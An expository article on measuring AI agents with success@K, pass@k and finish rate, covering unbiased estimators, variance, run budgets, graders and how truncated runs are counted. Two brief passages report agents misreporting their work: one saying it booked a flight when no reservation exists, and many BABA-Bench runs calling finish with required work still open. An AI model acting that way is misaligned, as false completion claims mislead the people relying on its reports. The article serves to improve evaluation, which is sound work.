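# Success@K and finish rate in the evaluation of AI agents: what they measure and how they can mislead

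## What do success@K and finish rate record?

Success@K and finish rate measure how an AI agent performs when it tries the same task several times. An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. It can read files, run commands, search the web or fill in forms, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Evaluators often give an agent several attempts because it may solve a task on one and fail on the next. Success@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. Finish rate is the share of attempts that the agent ends itself, with a right or wrong answer, before a limit or an error stops it.

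### One task and two runs at it

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests for software projects. One task, django-9296, involves Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that splits a long list into pages. The issue asks for a method that lets a programmer loop over those pages directly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this task to the same agent more than once and followed two of its attempts token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

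The agent combined the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with a scaffold called nano-agent. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task; researchers also call it a trajectory, rollout, trial or episode. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) represents a run as a list of triples, each containing a thought, an action and its result.

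The two runs on django-9296 were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a remark about searching for the Paginator class and the other with one about checking the Django source code. This small difference led to different first commands. In one run, the agent searched a single file whose path it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent then put the new method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed. In the other run, the agent searched a whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and succeeded.

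This is surprising because the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model should always take the most likely one, so two runs should be identical. Bjarnason and colleagues explain that rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation and the grouping of requests into batches all introduce small variations. Once one token differs, the model works from a different text, issues a different command and gets a different reply, and the runs grow further apart. Runs diverge sooner at higher temperatures. For DeepSWE-preview, another model in the same scaffold, the median first difference came at token 56 at temperature 0 and at token 5 at temperature 1. Tools and timing can add further variation. Over ten passes through all 500 tasks at temperature 0, the share of tasks the Qwen agent solved ranged from 14.4% to 18.0%.

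An agent's chance of succeeding at a task is defined only once two more things are fixed. The first is the budget, the limit on steps, tokens or time for one run. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) allowed coding agents 131,072 tokens of context and 150 turns per run, and counted a run as truncated if it went over either limit. Budgets vary a good deal. Among older coding agents, RepairAgent stopped at 40 iterations and OpenHands at 100.

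The other is the grader, meaning the test, program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. In Tang and colleagues' setup, the agent submits its patch by issuing a fixed command that prints it, and the evaluators then apply the patch in a fresh copy of the environment and run the tests there. For agents in business software, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a database with the expected state, and a single unwanted change fails the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* justifies this kind of grading by pointing out that an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

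### The definitions

With model, scaffold, budget and grader fixed, each task has a per-run success probability $p$, the chance that one run at it succeeds. Take $M$ tasks and write $p_i$ for the probability at task $i$. The average success rate of a single run, pass@1, is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i .$$

A run at task $i$ fails with probability $1-p_i$. If K runs are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^K$, and in every other case at least one succeeds. Averaging over the tasks gives

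$$\text{success@}K = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

At K = 1, success@K is pass@1. It can only rise or stay level as K grows, and any task with $p_i$ above zero, however small, contributes nearly a full point once K is large enough. The formula assumes that runs are independent, meaning that the evaluator resets the environment before each run and the agent carries nothing over from earlier ones. It therefore does not describe an agent that reads notes from its last failure. A separate measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), gives the probability that all K runs succeed, so it measures consistency, which success@K does not.

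Nobody observes $p_i$. Evaluators collect $n$ runs at a task, count the $c$ that succeed, and estimate success@K from those counts.

Finish rate needs neither K nor a grader. If $f_i$ is the probability that the agent itself ends a run at task $i$, then

$$\text{finish rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i ,$$

and when every task gets the same number of runs, the estimate is just the number of finished runs over the number of all runs.

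### From programs to runs

The idea behind success@K predates agents and comes from research on code generation. In *SPoC* (2019), Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues built a system that turned line-by-line pseudocode into C++ programs. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidates for each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, which it compiled and tested one after another. The main measure was "success rate at B", the fraction of problems for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials, the best method reached 44.7%, compared with about a quarter when using only the top translation of each line. A follow-up on the same data, *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), called the corresponding fraction "search efficiency".

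The trials in *SPoC* were steps in one guided search, so they were not independent. After a compilation error, the better methods marked down or ruled out the code that seemed to have caused it, so later trials used information from earlier failures.

The measure took its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. The paper calls the metric pass@k and credits it to Kulal and colleagues, but its k attempts were independent samples from the model. The test set, HumanEval, had 164 hand-written problems, each asking for one Python function and checked by an average of 7.7 unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when at least one of 100 samples had to pass. The problems varied widely in difficulty. On three examples in the paper, the probability that a single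 sample passed was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of k samples. They also suggested that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes approximates how programmers work, by trying an approach, finding the bug and trying again. The second interpretation made sense for a model that wrote a function in one go. Agents now try and fix things within a single run, so an agent evaluation has two quantities where Codex had one. K is the number of fresh starts, and the budget limits the trial and error within each start. The B of *SPoC* is arguably closer to the budget than to K.

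*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run may interact with its environment for at most T rounds. At T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k. The paper shows why T matters with a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the director's name first, then use it to search for the nationality. If each run allows only one search, repeating the attempt does not supply the missing step.

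Otherwise, the definition is the same for agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) still defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at the same task succeeds. But the thing being sampled has changed, and this has practical consequences.

Finish rate is worth recording because an agent may keep reading files and running tests until its budget runs out and the run is cut off. Such cutoffs hardly mattered for short programs like those Codex wrote, where sampling stopped once the model produced one of a few strings, such as the start of a new function or class.

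The probability $p$ also depends on the agent's setup, and a change of machine can change it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that varied only the computing resources and kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same. Success rates differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and most generous settings. On one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a large set of standard Python packages. This works under generous memory limits, but under tight ones the machine runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution.

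Agent runs are also expensive, so evaluators usually have to work with small n, and therefore small K. Chen and colleagues could draw 200 samples per problem, but Bjarnason and colleagues made ten passes per configuration, which took 60,000 runs and more than 25 billion tokens. *One Success Isn't Reliability* used 20 runs for each of its 507 tasks.

### The name success@K

"Success@K" has no standard definition, and most papers on agents use the term "pass@k" instead. Here, success@K means pass@k applied to agents.

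Success@K has an older, different meaning in information retrieval, the study of search engines. *The retrieval effectiveness of search engines on navigational queries* (2015) describes a measure called Success N, which records whether the right result appears among the first N; the Web Track of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations, computed it for N = 1, 5 and 10. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) still uses Success@K in a retrieval sense, to record whether a system retrieved at least one relevant item among K.

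Success@K for search engines and success@K for agents are easy to confuse because both require at least one hit in K. For a search engine, K is the number of results checked from the top of a single ranked list. If the right page is fourth, success@3 is 0 and success@5 is 1, and checking the same list again doesn't change either value. For an agent, K is the number of times it attempts the whole task from the start. The order of the runs doesn't matter, and the result is a probability even for a single task.

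### Three meanings of finishing

Researchers use terms for finishing even less consistently. "Finish" and "complete" can mean that the agent ended the run itself, submitted a valid result, or reached the goal.

In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, a run ends when the agent issues a finish command, when it repeats the same action five times in a row and the software declares it stuck, or when it reaches 30 steps. Only the finish command counts as a clean termination. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a similar measure for language models without tools, defining finishing as the share of derivations that end within a given number of tokens.

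A valid result is one that the grader can process, such as a patch that applies to the code without error, but it may still be wrong. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), which collected agent runs as training data, the agent ends a run with a submission command, and a test script then gives a verdict "independent of the model's own completion claim". The developers kept 11,653 of 11,944 runs from one collection, and 3,165 of the runs they kept had failed.

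*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that work in a web browser, uses "completion rate" to mean how often an agent reaches the goal. A task counts as complete only if all its success checks pass, so this completion rate is a success rate. The paper also reports a partial completion rate, which gives credit when any single check passes.

The definition of "finish" can reverse a result. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them (71%), the agent called the finish command before completing the required work, and in 219 it reached the action limit. Those 744 runs all count as finished if finishing means that the agent decided to stop, but none do if it means that the agent achieved the goal.

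Some environments end runs themselves, which further complicates the count. In the robotics benchmark *Mind2Act World* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made 450 runs in the standard setting. It stopped 223 of them itself, 52 ran out of budget, and 175 ended with a completion flag that the environment sets and that does not imply a full score. The finish rate is 88% if the flagged runs count as finished and 50% if they don't. In *RestoreBench* (2026), agents try to repair failed power-grid calculations. The environment closes a run as soon as a solution works, and the other runs end when the available moves or the time run out, so a separate finish rate would add no information.

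From here on, finish rate means the share of runs that the agent ended itself, by submitting or declaring itself done, whether or not the result was right. Truncated runs, even if the work was nearly complete, and runs that the environment closed do not count as finished, but they stay in the total. Tang and colleagues likewise keep unfinished runs in the denominator of pass@1 and count them as failures.

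### A four-task example

The calculations below use an invented example. One agent attempts each of four tasks ten times, with the same model, scaffold and budget in every run.

| Task | Runs | Successful runs | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Of the 40 runs, 16 succeeded and 28 finished, so pass@1 is 40% and the finish rate is 70%.

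## How is success@K estimated from a limited number of runs?

For a single task, success@K is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the probability that one run succeeds. With $p = 0.1$ and $K = 5$, this gives $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. Evaluators don't know $p$, so they have to estimate success@K from the $c$ successes they see in $n$ runs.

The simplest way to estimate success@K is to run the agent K times and check whether any run succeeded. This gives the right answer on average, but for a single task the result can only be 0 or 1. At $p = 0.1$ and K = 5, the estimate's standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) is 49 percentage points.

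### Counting groups of runs

Chen and colleagues reduced this noise by collecting more than K runs and using every possible group of K among them. From $n$ runs one can form $\binom{n}{K}$ different groups of K. If $c$ runs succeeded, $n-c$ failed, so $\binom{n-c}{K}$ of the groups contain only failures. The estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{success@}K} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}} .$$

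In the four-task example, task C had one success in ten runs. Ten runs form 252 groups of five, and 126 of those groups leave out the successful run, so the estimate is 0.5. Task B had five failures, which form only one all-failure group, so its estimate is 1 − 1/252, or 0.996. Task A had no failures, so its estimate is 1. Task D had no successes, so its estimate is 0, although ten failures do not prove that $p$ is zero. The mean over the four tasks is 62.4%, compared with a pass@1 of 40%.

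This estimator is unbiased: over many repeats of the whole evaluation, the estimates would average to the true value. Any five of the ten runs, chosen without looking at their results, are independent and all fail with probability $(1-p)^5$. This holds for each of the 252 groups, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also $(1-p)^5$. The groups overlap, which limits how much the extra runs reduce the noise but does not shift the average. For a task with $p = 0.1$, going from five runs to ten lowers the standard error of the success@5 estimate from 49 percentage points to 33.

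The binomial coefficients become unmanageable for large $n$. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples and K up to 100, and $\binom{200}{100}$ has 59 digits. Their code avoids the problem by cancelling common factors and multiplying the remaining terms one at a time:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{K}{i}\right).$$

For task C the product has one term, 1 − 5/10.

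### Why a success rate is not enough

A simpler method than counting is to estimate $p$ by $c/n$ and put that into $1-(1-p)^K$, but this underestimates success@K on average. For the individual tasks it gives 1, 0.969, 0.410 and 0, with a mean of 59.5%, about three points below the unbiased estimate. The bias arises because the curve $1-(1-p)^K$ is concave, rising steeply when $p$ is small and then flattening. If $c/n$ is too low, the result drops by more than it would rise if $c/n$ were too high by the same amount, so the errors do not cancel.

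The shortfall can be large when success is rare. With $p = 0.1$, the true success@5 is 41.0%, but this method gives 34.9% on average from ten runs and 39.7% from fifty. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when $n$ is more than five times K. The method also makes an agent look better the more often it is run, which makes comparisons between evaluations with different $n$ unreliable.

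Pooling the tasks before applying the formula is much worse. The agent succeeded in 16 of its 40 runs, so the pooled estimate for five attempts is $1-0.6^5$, or 92.2%, which is almost 30 points too high. That would be correct if the agent had a 40% chance at every task, but it always solved task A and never solved task D, so further attempts at either make no difference. The error again comes from the concave curve, but averaging over tasks first pushes the result up this time, and the error grows as the tasks differ more in difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu, in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate pass@k for each task before averaging.

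### Unit tests are not runs

The estimator also fails if evaluators count the wrong things. In coding benchmarks, a grader usually runs several unit tests on each submission, and the agent solves the task only if they all pass. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations that take $n$ to be the number of unit tests for one submission and $c$ to be the number that pass.

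Suppose one submission passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Both pass 40% of their tests and fail the task. If each test is wrongly counted as a run, the formula with K = 5 gives 0.976 for the first submission. It gives exactly 1 for the second, because three failed tests cannot fill a group of five. The correct count for each submission is one run and no successes, which is too little data to estimate success@5.

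Tests of the same submission all check the same code, so they are not separate attempts. A syntax error like the one in the failed django-9296 run can make many of them fail at once. More importantly, passing one test out of many is not success, so tests could not be counted as attempts even if they were independent.

Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents on ten tasks with eight runs per task. Counting tests gave pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while counting whole runs gave 0.125 for one agent and 0 for the other two. They also had the coding agent Claude Code attempt five tasks from SWE-bench Verified once each. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one task. These results illustrate how much counting tests instead of whole runs can inflate scores, but not how often evaluators make this mistake.

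### Uncertainty from runs and from tasks

Even a correctly calculated score depends on chance in two ways. The agent might have done better or worse on the same tasks, and the benchmark might have contained easier or harder tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. They treat the $M$ tasks as a random draw from a larger population, in which the per-run success probability varies from task to task with variance $\tau^2$. With $n$ runs per task, the variance of the estimated pass@1 is

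$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\widehat{\text{pass@1}}\right)=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nM} .$$

The $\tau^2$ term comes from differences between tasks and shrinks only with more tasks. The $p(1-p)$ term comes from variation between runs and shrinks with more tasks or more runs.

In the four-task example, variation between runs alone gives pass@1 a standard error of 4.6 points. Including the differences between tasks raises this to 23 points. The smaller figure is appropriate if the score describes only these four tasks. If the score is supposed to represent tasks of this kind in general, the larger figure applies, and ten times as many runs on the same four tasks would barely change it. The larger figure also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, so it does not account for developers deliberately choosing hard or similar tasks.

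A common mistake in calculating the standard error is to treat every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and obtained a mean of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. Adding more runs per task shrinks the incorrect figure further, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

The same reasoning applies to success@K, with $1-(1-p)^K$ in place of $p$. Milletarì and Kundu also derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimator for a single task. If $h_K(c)$ is the estimate that follows from $c$ successes,

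$$\operatorname{Var}\left(h_K(c)\mid p\right)=\sum_{c=0}^{n}h_K(c)^2\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}-\left[1-(1-p)^K\right]^2 .$$

In practice, one substitutes $c/n$ for $p$ here. This is acceptable for judging the size of the error, but it gives a standard error of zero whenever all runs succeed or all fail, which understates the uncertainty.

For the four tasks, the standard error of success@5 from variation between runs alone is 8.4 points, nearly twice that of pass@1. Almost all of it comes from task C. If the one successful run on that task had failed, the overall success@5 estimate would have dropped from 62.4% to 49.9%. If one more run had succeeded, it would have risen to 69.3%. Either change would have moved pass@1 by only 2.5 points. Success@K is thus most sensitive to tasks on which the agent rarely succeeds, and a few lucky or unlucky runs on them can change the estimate substantially.

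*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, gives a rule of thumb that between 2K and 4K samples per task are enough, based on the largest possible error over all values of $p$. For MBPP, a set of 974 short programming problems, the worst-case 95% margins were 1.4 and 2.0 points in the two settings it considered. But the rule depends on having many tasks. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the same numbers of samples would give worst-case margins of 6 to 9 points.

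### How much scores vary on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of real coding agents, which show how much results vary between runs. They used three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding; and the larger Devstral-2, with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature, with ten passes for each of the twelve combinations.

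The gap between the best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations, and the standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Most papers report a single pass, and a gain of two or three points between two such passes could easily come from chance.

Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 0.6. Qwen3-32B in nano-agent solved 16.4% of tasks on average at both temperatures, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 points at temperature 0.6. Ten passes are too few to conclude that temperature 0 makes scores noisier.

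Temperature 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0. In R2E-Gym, its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent showed no clear difference, with 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for reproducibility may therefore measure a weaker agent and still get a different score each time.

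Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated pass@5 and pass^5 (the chance that all five runs succeed) from the ten passes. The last column of this table adds the estimate of pass@5 produced by the pooling error described above, which puts the average success rate into $1-(1-p)^5$.

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 | Pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% |
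| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

The largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where pass@1 was 35.4%. The pooled formula is 35 points too high for DeepSWE-preview and 23 for Devstral-2, so the error is as serious on a real benchmark as in the invented example.

These standard deviations measure variation between repeated passes through the same 500 tasks, so they exclude the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. They also come only from agents that solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. An agent that solves nearly everything should have a score that varies less, because the variance of a run with success probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1.

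### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out whether one agent is better than another, an evaluator can calculate the required number of passes in advance. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for comparing two averages. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between passes and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, each agent needs

$$r\geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

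passes. The two $z$ values set the risk of error. With $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, the test reports a difference between two equally good agents 5% of the time. With $z_\beta = 0.84$, it detects a real difference of size $\Delta$ 80% of the time.

Take a difference of 3 points and the median standard deviation from the experiment, 1.5 points:

$$r\geq 2\left(\frac{2.8\times 1.5}{3}\right)^2=2\times 1.4^2=3.92 .$$

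Each agent needs four passes, or 2,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. It needs six if the standard deviation is 1.8 points, the largest observed. The formula assumes $\sigma$ is known, so an evaluator who has to estimate it from the same few passes should also plan for about six.

The number of passes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference takes a single pass, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Using a smaller benchmark doesn't reduce the total number of runs. With 50 tasks of similar difficulty, the variance between passes would be ten times as large, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 40 passes, or the same 2,000 runs per agent.

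Bjarnason and colleagues also advise reporting pass@k and pass^k together with pass@1, but their figures for the number of passes apply only to pass@1. Estimating success@5 this way requires at least five runs per task, and its standard error can be considerably larger than that of pass@1, as it was for task C.

### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) argues that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k because the rankings are unstable when there are few runs. It proposes estimating the underlying success probability $p$ by Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (a distribution of plausible values) and update it with the results. With a uniform prior, all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally plausible before the runs. After $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate of $p$ is $(c+1)/(n+2)$, which is the observed success rate after adding one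 extra success and one extra failure.

For the four tasks, this gives 0.917, 0.5, 0.167 and 0.083, with a mean of 41.7%. The method also gives a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the 95% credible interval is about 32% to 52%. Given the prior, the true value lies in this range with 95% probability. Tasks A and D contribute to this uncertainty, whereas the usual formula treats their success probabilities as known exactly.

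Hariri and colleagues tested the method on four mathematics competitions, using up to 80 runs per question, and counted the runs needed for a ranking of 11 models to settle into its final order. On HMMT 2025, their method took an average of 44 runs and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49. Neither method gave a reliably stable ranking for AIME 2025. Hariri and colleagues recommend that evaluators declare no winner when two models' intervals overlap. By that standard, separating two simulated models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions took about 200 runs per question.

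With a uniform prior, the Bayesian score ranks models in exactly the same order as pass@1. Hariri and colleagues used the pass@1 ranking after 80 runs as the correct answer, which puts pass@k at a disadvantage. A model that solves a few tasks every time and a model that solves many tasks occasionally can rank differently at pass@1 and pass@8, and both rankings can be right. The experiment is good evidence that pass@1 is the more stable basis for a ranking, but the Bayesian score does not measure how often K attempts produce at least one success.

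One of their objections to pass@k, that its variance had no closed-form expression, also no longer holds, because Milletarì and Kundu have since supplied one. The credible interval accounts for variation between runs on a fixed set of questions, but not for variation from the choice of questions.

Bayesian methods can estimate pass@k itself, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. After ten failures in ten runs, a uniform prior implies an expected success@5 of 31%, which is hard to believe for a task the agent may be unable to do. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues instead learn the prior from the results on all the tasks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. This pools information about how difficulty varies, without wrongly giving every task the same average success rate.

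### Going beyond the number of runs

The unbiased estimator requires K to be no larger than $n$, the number of runs per task, because it averages over groups of K different runs. With ten runs per task, for example, it cannot estimate success@20, and adding more tasks does not change this.

One run per task is not enough to estimate success@K for K greater than 1, because it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same result again. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a very large benchmark. It might have a 40% chance of solving each task, in which case success@5 is 92.2%. Or it might always solve the same 40% of tasks and never solve the rest, in which case success@5 is 40%. With one run per task, adding more tasks would not distinguish these two cases.

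Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that with $n$ runs per task, the distribution of success counts determines the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^n$ over the tasks, but not the averages of higher powers. The chance that all K runs of a task fail, $(1-p)^K$, expands into powers up to $p^K$, so when K is greater than $n$, success@K depends on averages that the data do not determine. Apart from some special cases, many different values of success@K then fit the same counts equally well. In one of their examples, two distributions of task difficulty give identical results at 64 runs per task, but as K grows, the failure rate falls as $1/(K+1)$ under one and exponentially under the other.

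Singh and Singh used a public collection of 10,000 model answers to each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They asked what an evaluation with 16 answers per problem could establish about pass@1000, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. The highest failure rate compatible with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. Such a ratio can exaggerate the practical difference. For example, failure rates of 0.001% and 2.6% are 2,600 times apart, but the success rates are 99.999% and 97.4%. With 64 answers per problem, the range for the mathematics problems in the worst case shrank to about 3%.

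Forecasting beyond $n$ therefore requires an assumption about how $p$ varies between tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) found that the standard ways of fitting a curve to the results predict poorly from limited data, and modelled more carefully how the data are generated. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit one or more beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success counts. They tested this on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks in mathematics and science, each with 80 runs per task. From five runs per task, they predicted pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60 with a mean error of 1.4 to 6.6 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 15 points for putting $c/n$ into the formulas.

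The assumption can also fail badly. On the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, Singh and Singh found a model that solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts but solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A beta distribution fitted to 16 or 64 attempts would probably miss such an isolated case. When Singh and Singh slightly smoothed the observed success rates, the forecast understated the remaining failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. This is compatible with the results of Tironi and colleagues, who checked forecasts only up to 60 attempts and measured average error in percentage points. Neither paper tested agents, whose runs are longer and whose benchmarks are often smaller.

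When K is no larger than $n$, Tironi and colleagues found the unbiased estimator more accurate than their model in every comparison, and they recommend the model only for larger K and for intervals. The intervals can still be wide, and they spanned 25 to 30 points with 30 competition problems and five runs each. Singh and Singh recommend reporting forecasts, such as success@100 from ten runs per task, separately from direct estimates, such as success@10 from the same runs, and stating the assumptions behind the forecasts.

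## What does a finish rate show, and what does it leave out?

Estimating success@K requires only the number of runs and the number that succeeded, so a run that ends with a wrong patch counts the same as one that runs out of time halfway through a good patch. Finish rate separates these two cases, which helps explain why an agent fails. It is much weaker evidence of the agent's ability, since any agent can finish every run by stopping immediately.

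Some earlier benchmarks report figures similar to a finish rate. TravelPlanner (2024), a benchmark in which agents plan trips, has a "delivery rate", the share of tasks for which the agent produces a plan within the step limit. MLE-bench (2024), which uses machine-learning competitions, counts how many runs make a submission and how many make a valid one. Both benchmarks score the quality of the plan or submission separately.

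### How runs end

Most runs end in one of six ways.

| Ending | What happens | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agent completes the work and hands it in | Yes |
| Early stop | The agent hands in its work or declares itself done with required work still open | Yes |
| Step limit | The agent uses up its allowed actions or turns | No |
| Context limit | The run's text fills the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once | No |
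| Timeout | The clock runs out | No |
| Error | The model, the scaffold or the environment breaks down | No |

These categories can overlap. In *BABA-Bench*, an agent may still call the finish command once after using all 150 actions, so a run can both reach the limit and finish. Errors also need sorting by cause. *BABA-Bench* uses a language model to translate the agent's requests into moves in a simulated world, and when the translation fails, the developers repeat the run instead of counting the failure against the agent. A crash should count against the agent if it happened because the agent deleted a file it needed.

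Which limit a run hits depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening an agent's history, using nearly 35,000 runs of three open-weight models. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.7-Flash often hit the time limit when it had to summarise its whole history, while Devstral-Small-2 often hit the step limit when the scaffold cleared old tool outputs at every step. Shortening the history can also slow runs down. On Terminal-Bench, some methods cut a Qwen agent's token use to about a third, but its runs took 20% to 80% longer.

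### Finish rate times success among finished runs

Let $f_i$ be the probability that the agent finishes a run at task $i$, and $s_i$ the probability that a finished run succeeds. If an unfinished run cannot succeed, the per-run success probability is

$$p_i = f_i \times s_i .$$

The same relation holds for the counts over a whole benchmark:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{finish rate} \times \text{success rate among finished runs}.$$

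In the four-task example, this gives

$$\frac{16}{40}=\frac{28}{40}\times\frac{16}{28}, \qquad 0.40 = 0.70 \times 0.571 .$$

Of the agent's 24 failed runs, half ended with a wrong result and half with a cutoff.

The success rate among finished runs has to be calculated from all tasks' runs pooled together. Calculating it for each task and then averaging gives 44.8%, and multiplying that by the finish rate gives 31%, which understates the overall success rate. The average is too low because the agent finishes most often on the tasks it does well, but averaging gives every task equal weight.

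The identity also depends on the grader. In some evaluations a run can succeed without finishing, because the grader checks the state of the files or the machine whenever the run ends. Satish and colleagues give a passing test result priority over the way a run ended, so a run that a limit cut off can still count as a success. The full formula then has a second term:

$$p_i = f_i s_i + (1-f_i)u_i ,$$

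where $u_i$ is the probability that an unfinished run succeeds. An agent might fix a bug at step 60, keep checking its work until step 100, and never submit. One grader would pass this run and another would fail it.

### Counting, dropping or resuming truncated runs

Evaluators can treat a truncated run as a failure, leave it out, or let it continue. This choice can change the score by more than the difference between two agents. The last row below is a hypothetical case in which 3 of the 12 truncated runs succeed with more time.

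| Treatment of the 12 truncated runs | Successes / runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 16 / 40 | 40% |
| Dropped | 16 / 28 | 57% |
| Resumed, and 3 succeed | 19 / 40 | 47.5% |

Counting unfinished runs as failures gives the chance of success within the stated budget, which is usually what an evaluation is meant to measure. It also keeps the number of runs the same for every task and agent.

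Dropping truncated runs distorts the success rate unless cutoffs happen at random. Agents tend to run out of budget on tasks they find hard, so dropping those runs removes mostly difficult work. Suppose the agent in the example got worse and never finished a run on tasks C and D. It would lose its one success on task C, and its true success rate would fall from 40% to 37.5%. But with truncated runs dropped, its score would rise to 15 out of 18, or 83%.

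Dropping the truncated runs also distorts success@K. Task C is left with one success in six runs instead of one in ten, which raises its success@5 estimate from 0.5 to 0.83. Task D keeps only four runs, too few to estimate success@5. An evaluator who therefore left out task D would report a success@5 of 94.4% instead of 62.4%.

Comparisons of resource use have the same problem. Satish and colleagues include all runs when they calculate success, but exclude runs that hit the time limit from their main comparisons of tokens, cost and latency. A method that causes many timeouts can therefore look cheaper and faster than it is. They report separately how runs ended, so readers can see where this might matter.

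*When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach to unfinished runs. The study gave an agent that searches the web and analyses data three runs at each question. If a run exceeds its step or time budget without a final answer, the agent resumes from its existing context, with up to five retries before the evaluators score the question. Su and colleagues point out that discarding timeouts would bias accuracy towards the easier questions. They apply the same retry rule to every method they compare.

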